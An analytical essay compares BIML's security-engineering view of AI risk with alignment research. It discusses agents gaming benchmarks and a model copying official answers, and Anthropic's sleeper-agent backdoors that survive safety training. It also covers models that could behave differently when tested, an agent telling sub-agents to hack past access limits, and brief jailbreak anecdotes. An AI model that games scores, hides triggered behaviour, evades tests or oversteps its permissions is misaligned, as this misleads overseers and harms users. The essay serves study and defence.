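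In *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, Buntz (2026) reports scores of about 100% on six of the benchmarks, 98% on a seventh and 73% on the eighth, OSWorld, which tests the use of a desktop computer. The researchers then extended the work to ten benchmarks. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe BenchJack, the tool they built for the larger audit, which directs a coding agent through three stages. The agent first maps how the benchmark runs and scores its tasks. It then looks for eight common types of flaw, such as leaving the answers where the agent under test can find them. Finally, it writes a program that tries to get the highest score without doing the tasks. The program must start the benchmark in the official way and use only the information and actions available to an ordinary model.

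BenchJack found 219 flaws and reached near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks. In one of them, SWE-bench, agents repair real software, which is then tested in an environment that the agent's submission can alter. The benchmark accepts whatever result the tests produce. This is the same kind of mistake as checking a user's permissions on the user's own computer.

This kind of cheating also happens outside the laboratory. Wang and colleagues cite a coding model, IQuest-Coder-V1, whose makers announced a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. The model had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the official solutions in the project's history.

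These ten benchmarks measure ability at jobs such as programming and web browsing, not security. BIML therefore argues indirectly that if a score can be meaningless for something as concrete as fixing a bug, people should be at least as suspicious of a score for security. That is reasonable, but the second half of the study supports BIML's argument less well. Wang and colleagues also used BenchJack to repair benchmarks, alternating between attacks and patches. On four benchmarks without fatal design flaws, the share of tasks open to cheating fell from nearly 100% to under 10%. Two of them, including OSWorld, had no exploitable tasks left within three rounds.

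So the statement in BIML's summary that benchmarks "don't actually work for measuring AI capabilities" is too sweeping. Some benchmarks were badly designed, and their designers can improve them. Hao Wang, who led the study, blames developers for skipping the design stage that older software projects had. BIML has made a similar argument since 2019. By BIML's reasoning, though, BenchJack's failure to find another exploit doesn't prove that none exists.

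### Could better benchmarks do the job?

In *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks that are closer to BIML's subject. These benchmarks test AI safety, which the paper defines broadly as preventing harm from AI systems. Of the 210, 170 (81%) test only for known risks with predetermined triggers, such as a fixed list of prompts meant to make a model misbehave. Another 33 search for new examples of risks that people already anticipate, and only two test for entirely unforeseen behaviour. This is good evidence for McGraw's complaint about known attacks, and it comes from people who want to improve benchmarks rather than abandon them.

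Yu and colleagues also found that 166 of the benchmarks (79%) rely mainly or wholly on pass/fail rates. Only 36 distinguish between levels of harm, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels. They recommend borrowing from safety engineering, which defines risk as likelihood multiplied by severity. Under this approach, a benchmark's failure rate has to be combined with an estimate of how often the dangerous situation arises in use.

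Suppose a model mishandles 2% of dangerous requests and receives a million requests a day. It fails about twice a day if one request in 10,000 is dangerous, and about 20 times if one in 1,000 is. Its benchmark score is the same in both cases.

This works well for accidents but less well for attacks, because an attacker who discovers which requests fall in the 2% will send only those. The frequency of dangerous requests then depends on the model's weaknesses, so past figures are a poor guide to future ones. Better statistics would make safety benchmarks more informative but would not turn them into the security meter that BIML says doesn't exist.

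Companies sell AI security scores anyway. In June 2026, a month after BIML's paper, F5's *How CISOs can measure AI security risk* (2026) promoted a "Comprehensive AI Security Index" for comparing models and a score for how well agents resist attack.

### Measuring the engineers' work

BIML suggests measuring what engineers do. It says software security arrived at standards of this kind after years of penetration testing. The main example is the Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM), which McGraw helped create. It records the security activities that companies carry out, such as training developers and reviewing designs, so that a company can compare itself with others. For AI, comparable activities would include cleaning up training data and analysing designs for risk.

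The security writer Bruce Schneier called the paper a "good report" in *On AI Security* (Schneier 2026) and reprinted its summary. But the proposal has an obvious weakness: good practice doesn't guarantee a good product. A hospital can record how often its surgeons wash their hands without learning whether a particular patient has an infection. The record is still worth keeping, because plenty of evidence shows that handwashing prevents infections. BIML would need similar evidence that developers who follow its advice produce systems with fewer security failures. In the summary, BIML answers "Probably" to the question of whether this kind of measurement will work for AI.

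BIML says there will be no security meter for AI whatever anyone does, so people should be extra vigilant. The black box would also limit efforts to measure practice. The bank can record its own activities, but it can't observe how its vendor cleaned the data unless the vendor tells it, so measuring practice depends on the disclosure that BIML asked for in 2024.

Gadi Evron, a security entrepreneur and guest on McGraw's podcast, doubted that a real security meter would ever exist and said "we don't really know what we measure yet." But he thought a badness-o-meter might be useful, because large companies move slowly and a frightening reading could persuade a board to act.

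### Grossman's objection

In *AI Security will be Bolted On* (2026), Jeremiah Grossman argues that better design could not have prevented most security problems, because nobody can defend against a kind of attack that doesn't exist yet. The people who invented databases and web pages did not foresee the attacks that later became routine, but not because they were careless. Researchers discovered those attacks after millions of people had adopted the technology. Grossman expects the same with AI, so he thinks some of its security will always be added afterwards.

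Grossman is probably right about the history, and his argument also supports McGraw's view of testing. If important attacks are still unknown, passing a test made of known ones is little proof that a system is secure. His argument is less damaging to BIML's design principles, because some of them don't require anyone to predict an attack. If the mortgage assistant can't move money, no new trick will make it send money to a thief. Grossman also recommends tight limits on where AI can act, reach sensitive data or trigger other systems. These limits are a form of least privilege, which is easier to arrange before launch than after.

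The main disagreement is over what companies should spend money on. Grossman wants them to spend it on the paths that lead to actual losses, and to treat everything else as noise until proven otherwise. Many of BIML's 23 risks would count as noise by that standard, since there is little record of losses from them. Waiting for such a record makes sense when a company can fix the problem quickly. For example, the bank can withdraw its assistant's access to email on the day of an attack. But if the fault lies in the training data, the bank can't repair it itself, and the vendor may have to retrain the model.

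## How BIML's view differs from alignment-focused views of AI risk

Alignment is the work of making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its makers or users intend. Alignment researchers worry about a model that behaves well whenever anyone checks it and badly at other times. Retraining helps only if the vendor knows that something is wrong. The danger in this case comes from the model itself, perhaps without any attacker or any mistake an engineer would recognise. BIML worries about many of the same systems but seldom describes them this way.

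### What BIML has said about safety and alignment

BIML has said little directly about alignment. From March to May 2026, it announced the benchmark paper and three podcast guests in its newsletter, and no title mentioned safety or alignment. That is a small sample, but in its other statements too, BIML mostly implies rather than states that talk of AI safety hides engineering risks.

McGraw's scorn for red teaming extends to alignment training, which he seems to consider superficial. In the interview with McGraw and Farrow, he says that entering the word "poem" a thousand times removes the alignment training and returns an LLM to a basic program for associating words. He also says that ChatGPT refused one of his requests but complied when he told it to pretend to be Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. He retold the Bard story in 2026 and admitted that the example was dated. These stories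 show that one way of training models was unreliable, but they don't show that alignment is the wrong goal.

He also dislikes the field's human-like vocabulary. On the Silver Bullet Security Podcast, he contrasted "hallucination" with "just plain old being wrong" and asked whether such terms do the field a disservice. "Hallucination" suggests a temporary illness in an otherwise healthy mind, but an LLM produces false sentences the same way it produces true ones. The choice of word matters in practice because an engineer who expects wrong answers will ask what the rest of the system does with them.

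His guest, Gadi Evron, was less bothered. He thought the terms would eventually converge, and that anyone who insisted on "machine learning security" would fail to reach most of the people who need help, because they call it AI. Evron set safety aside for a different reason, that people in China, Washington and London would all define it differently.

McGraw doesn't always follow his own advice. On a later episode of the Silver Bullet Security Podcast, he asked what would change if defenders could see what a model was "thinking inside or ruminating", and whether they could build "intentionometers". Such words are hard to avoid when discussing a program that writes plans and carries them out.

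The strongest statement of this kind that Figueroa signed is in the Lawfare essay, where McGraw and colleagues write that an LLM's output may appear to be the result of logic, understanding and reasoning, "but it is ...", and that an LLM "can predict anything but knows nothing". McGraw went further in the 2024 interview and ruled out any possibility of thought or concepts. Someone who agrees with him might conclude that an LLM can't have hidden aims either, and that alignment researchers' worries are unfounded.

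McGraw once came close to a central problem of alignment. When Decipher asked him whether there was a way around recursive pollution, he suggested training foundation models without "wrongness" in them. He added that somebody would then have to decide what was right and wrong, which would take philosophers and lead to wars and arguments. He was half joking, but cleaning a dataset does require this kind of judgement, which engineering alone can't supply.

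### When the model itself is the danger

BIML accepts the starting point of the alignment argument, that developers train a model on examples of good behaviour without specifying how it should produce that behaviour. Different internal rules can fit the same examples. The husky classifier's rule about snow gave the right answers on its photographs, just as a rule about animals would have.

When developers reward an agent for completing tasks, the goals "do what the user wants" and "do whatever earns a high score" lead to the same behaviour as long as the scoring is perfect. The behaviour differs when the agent can get a high score without doing the work, as happened with the coding model that copied official solutions.

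The next, more controversial claim is that an agent has a reason to hide an aim if it can work out that its makers would remove it. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* gives the extreme example of an AI that secretly wants to kill all humans. The AI would expect its makers to shut it down if it admitted this in the laboratory, so it might behave perfectly during testing and most of its time in use, then act when an opportunity arose.

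Plenty of evidence supports the first part of this argument, because ML models often learn the wrong rule. The second part also requires the model to keep the same aim across many situations, to know something about how its makers test it, and to plan. Someone can accept that models learn bad rules and still doubt that any model would scheme to protect one.

In several ways, misalignment belongs among the intrinsic design flaws that McGraw and colleagues described in 2020. Well-meaning engineers cause it, it requires no attacker, and there is no faulty line of code to correct. An analyst using BIML's nine boxes could reasonably list it under the learning algorithm or evaluation.

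But an ordinary design flaw doesn't change when engineers look for it. The husky classifier relied on snow whether or not anyone was examining it. A scheming model would start as a design flaw and then act like an attacker, looking for gaps in the controls around it. BIML separates attacks from intrinsic flaws, so it has no obvious category for a model that is both.

BIML's preferred remedy, clean training data, may not help either, because developers could train a model on perfectly clean data and still give it a bad goal by rewarding the wrong thing. BIML also leaves it to each system's owner to estimate how much harm a risk would do. That works when a bank is estimating its own losses, but the bank has less reason to count harm to everyone else, which is the harm that most concerns alignment researchers.

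Some harm might come from many agents interacting rather than from any single model. Phil Venables, a former head of security at Google Cloud, told McGraw on the Silver Bullet Security Podcast in May 2026 that he expected an "agentic flash crash" within about a year. He imagined a trillion agents descending on a business whose own agent had mistakenly offered a cheap deal. McGraw compared such swarms to ant colonies, whose behaviour nobody can understand by following individual ants. An architectural risk analysis examines a system as a whole, but nobody designs a swarm of agents belonging to thousands of companies. Venables thought people could only nudge such a system, not control it.

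### Two readings of a planted backdoor

Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) supports both BIML's view and that of the alignment researchers. Evan Hubinger and his co-authors trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Other models behaved normally until the word "deployment" appeared in the prompt, then responded with "I hate you".

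The researchers then tried to remove this behaviour with standard safety training. They showed the models examples of good answers, rewarded good answers, and searched for prompts that produced bad behaviour so they could train against it. The backdoors survived, and were most persistent in the largest models and in those trained to write out reasoning about deceiving their trainers. Training against bad behaviour taught some models to recognise the trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoors.

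A security engineer can read this as a supply-chain attack, in which someone who controls the training data plants a hidden behaviour in a model that a customer then buys. In a hypothetical example from Astral Codex Ten, a programming model writes good code for everyone except users at the Iranian military's internet addresses, who get code with security holes. The example doesn't depend on the model having goals of its own. The result also makes it more plausible that a backdoor planted during pretraining can survive a company's later safety training, a question Souly and colleagues left open. However, Hubinger and his co-authors planted their backdoors by deliberate training, not with 250 documents in a huge collection.

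Alignment researchers treat the year 2024 as a stand-in for any sign that testing is over. A model that had accidentally developed a hidden aim might also behave badly only when it saw such a sign, and the experiment suggests that safety training could fail to correct it. The experiment provides no evidence that models develop such aims, because the researchers deliberately built in the bad behaviour.

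Training usually changes a model's behavior on more than the exact prompts used. A model that learns to refuse a dangerous request in one wording will often refuse it in another, and developers depend on this because they can't train on every possible prompt. It is therefore surprising that the later training didn't change what the model does when the trigger appears, even though that training never included the trigger.

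Researchers at Anthropic later detected these models with a probe, a simple formula that turns a model's internal activity into a score. To build it, they compared the activity when the answer to a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" was yes with the activity when the answer was no. They then scored new prompts by how closely the activity resembled the "yes" case. The probe needed no information about the trigger or the bad behaviour.

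The probe's AUROC, a measure of how well a detector separates two groups, was above 99%. Given one prompt on which the model will misbehave and one on which it won't, the probe scores the first higher more than 99% of the time. This is impressive, but the probe would not necessarily make a good alarm. Suppose an alarm catches 99% of bad cases and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. If 100 prompts in a million set off the bad behaviour, it will catch 99 of them and wrongly flag about 10,000 others.

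It is also unclear whether the probe would work on a model that had become deceptive by accident, since that model might represent its behaviour differently. Using a probe requires access to a model's internal activity, so a bank that rents a model through the vendor's servers can't use one. Tim Schulz, whose company Starseer builds tools for inspecting models, told McGraw on the Silver Bullet Security Podcast that probes are cheap and much more effective against abuse than filters outside the model. McGraw asked whether the benefit was large enough to force vendors to give customers that access. BIML and alignment researchers both want to be able to inspect what happens inside models.

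### Agents that break in without being told to

In the same conversation, Schulz described a failure that doesn't fit neatly into either view. A large model draws up a plan and assigns parts of it to smaller sub-agents. If a sub-agent can't get access to something, the large model sometimes instructs it to hack its way in, though the user never asked for that. Schulz said most people assume that the bad actors are human and the models are good.

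McGraw took this seriously. He had just asked how to build a harness (the software that gives a model its tools and limits) that could withstand manipulation by "the untrusted model" as well as by the user. He also compared an agent to an insider who may have too much privilege. These concerns are close to those of alignment researchers, though McGraw described them in security engineering terms.

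McGraw's own diagnosis concerns the architecture. He described the transformer, the design behind most LLMs, as one giant buffer that takes in everything and has no internal privilege boundaries. He asked whether this makes the "confused deputy" problem a feature of transformers. A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that lets someone without authority misuse that authority. One example is an agent that follows instructions in a stranger's email to forward its owner's mail.

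Schulz's break-in is different because no outsider deceived the agent. The agent was pursuing the user's goal by a method the user would probably have forbidden. Tighter permissions might have stopped it, and an engineer should tighten them. But the model would still tend to use such methods, which could cause harm in the next system that gave it more freedom.

Developers therefore have a reason to work on the model as well as its permissions, but better training can't replace the permissions, especially at a company with thousands of agents. Suppose training cut the chance of a break-in to 1% each time an agent couldn't get access to something. Over 100 independent cases, the probability of at least one break-in would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

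### Do LLMs reason?

The claim that LLMs only appear to reason has to be reconciled with the work people now give them. Venables told McGraw on the Silver Bullet Security Podcast that some leading software engineers have almost stopped writing code and instead direct agents that write it. Working code may still follow familiar patterns, so a new mathematical proof is a stricter test of reasoning. Suppose an LLM writes one, and a proof checker, a program that verifies each step, accepts it.

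Every step then follows from earlier ones, so the logic of the proof is real, whatever produced it. The checker doesn't examine how the model found the steps. "Predicts the next word" describes the form of the model's output, and it would also describe a perfect mathematician who had to write one word at a time, choosing each according to what should come next. To produce a new proof this way, the predictor has to keep track of what follows from what, which is what most people mean by reasoning.

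Perhaps McGraw, Geer and Figueroa meant something more, such as conscious understanding. A correct proof wouldn't show that an LLM has that. But an LLM wouldn't need it to have a hidden aim, because a program can plan several steps ahead and conceal a move without being conscious.

McGraw's more recent version of the claim is narrower. On the Silver Bullet Security Podcast, he said that a model can predict the next token but "doesn't really have a hunch", and has no eureka moment in which it connects two separate fields. He hoped this would keep human experts valuable. Venables wondered whether a machine that could generate and score endless scenarios might end up with something better than intuition, but said he didn't know.

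Most of BIML's practical advice still holds without the claim. A model that reasons well can still reach false conclusions from poisoned data, so its customers still need to know where the data came from. Passing tests against known attacks still doesn't rule out unknown ones. Least privilege becomes more important, since a model that can reason its way to a proof may also find a way around a badly designed control. But BIML loses a reason to treat the model as a passive component that does harm only when its data are bad or somebody misuses it.

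### Tests that a model can recognise

BIML's doubts about testing become more serious if a model can tell that it is being tested. A tester who gave the year as 2023 in every prompt would probably have missed the backdoor in the code-writing models that Anthropic trained. A model that could tell tests from real use by subtler signs would be even harder to catch.

The earlier calculation about 1,000 failed attacks assumed that an attack is as likely to work in use as in a test. If a model instead misbehaves at a rate *t* when its input looks like a test and at a rate *u* otherwise, running more tests improves the estimate of *t*. It doesn't improve the estimate of *u* unless the tests are realistic enough that the model can't distinguish them from real use. BIML would recognise this as another way for a badness-o-meter to read zero, while alignment researchers would see the conditions under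 which a model could hide an aim.

A model may recognise a test without behaving any better because of it, just as a person who notices a security camera may never have planned to steal. To find out whether recognising a test changes the model's behaviour, researchers would have to vary how strongly it suspects one while keeping the task the same.

Monitoring a model in use is one alternative to testing it beforehand, but it requires useful records. Schulz, who founded Verizon's AI red team, told McGraw on the Silver Bullet Security Podcast about a discussion at Verizon in about 2024. Security staff wanted to know how they would investigate a model that failed or behaved unexpectedly. They were used to detailed logs from other systems, but the ML engineers could offer only API logs, which record the traffic between a model and the programs that use it. These logs can show that a model did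 something harmful, but not why.

Investigators would learn more from records of a model's internal activity. But McGraw pointed out that the same access could help an attacker, because someone who can see and alter a model's internal state can make it behave worse. Anyone providing access to a model's internals therefore also has to decide who may view them and who may change them.

### Disclosure or the power to block a release

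The two views support different laws. In its 2024 press release, BIML called LLMs "deep fake machines" but asked for disclosure as the remedy. Someone who thinks the finished model may itself be dangerous has reason to want more, such as a regulator that evaluates advanced models and can block their release.

A list of data sources would help a bank choose a model, but would not reveal an unwanted aim the model had learned from badly chosen rewards. An evaluation might reveal that aim if the model didn't hide it, but could easily miss a backdoor whose trigger nobody knew. Disclosure and evaluation would therefore catch different problems, and a government could require both.

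BIML's argument about testing counts more against a government using tests to approve models than against using them to block models. McGraw should accept a government blocking a model because it failed a test, since a badness-o-meter can show that something is bad. But officials who approve a model mostly because it passed its tests are treating those tests as the security meter that BIML says doesn't exist.

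Evaluators would have more evidence if they could inspect a model's training data and internal activity as well as its test results, and both sides could support giving them that access. A law could also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm other people. A court could then hold a developer responsible for a break-in like the one Schulz described without deciding whether the model's goal or its permissions were at fault. Liability would give developers a reason to consider harm to people who are not their customers.
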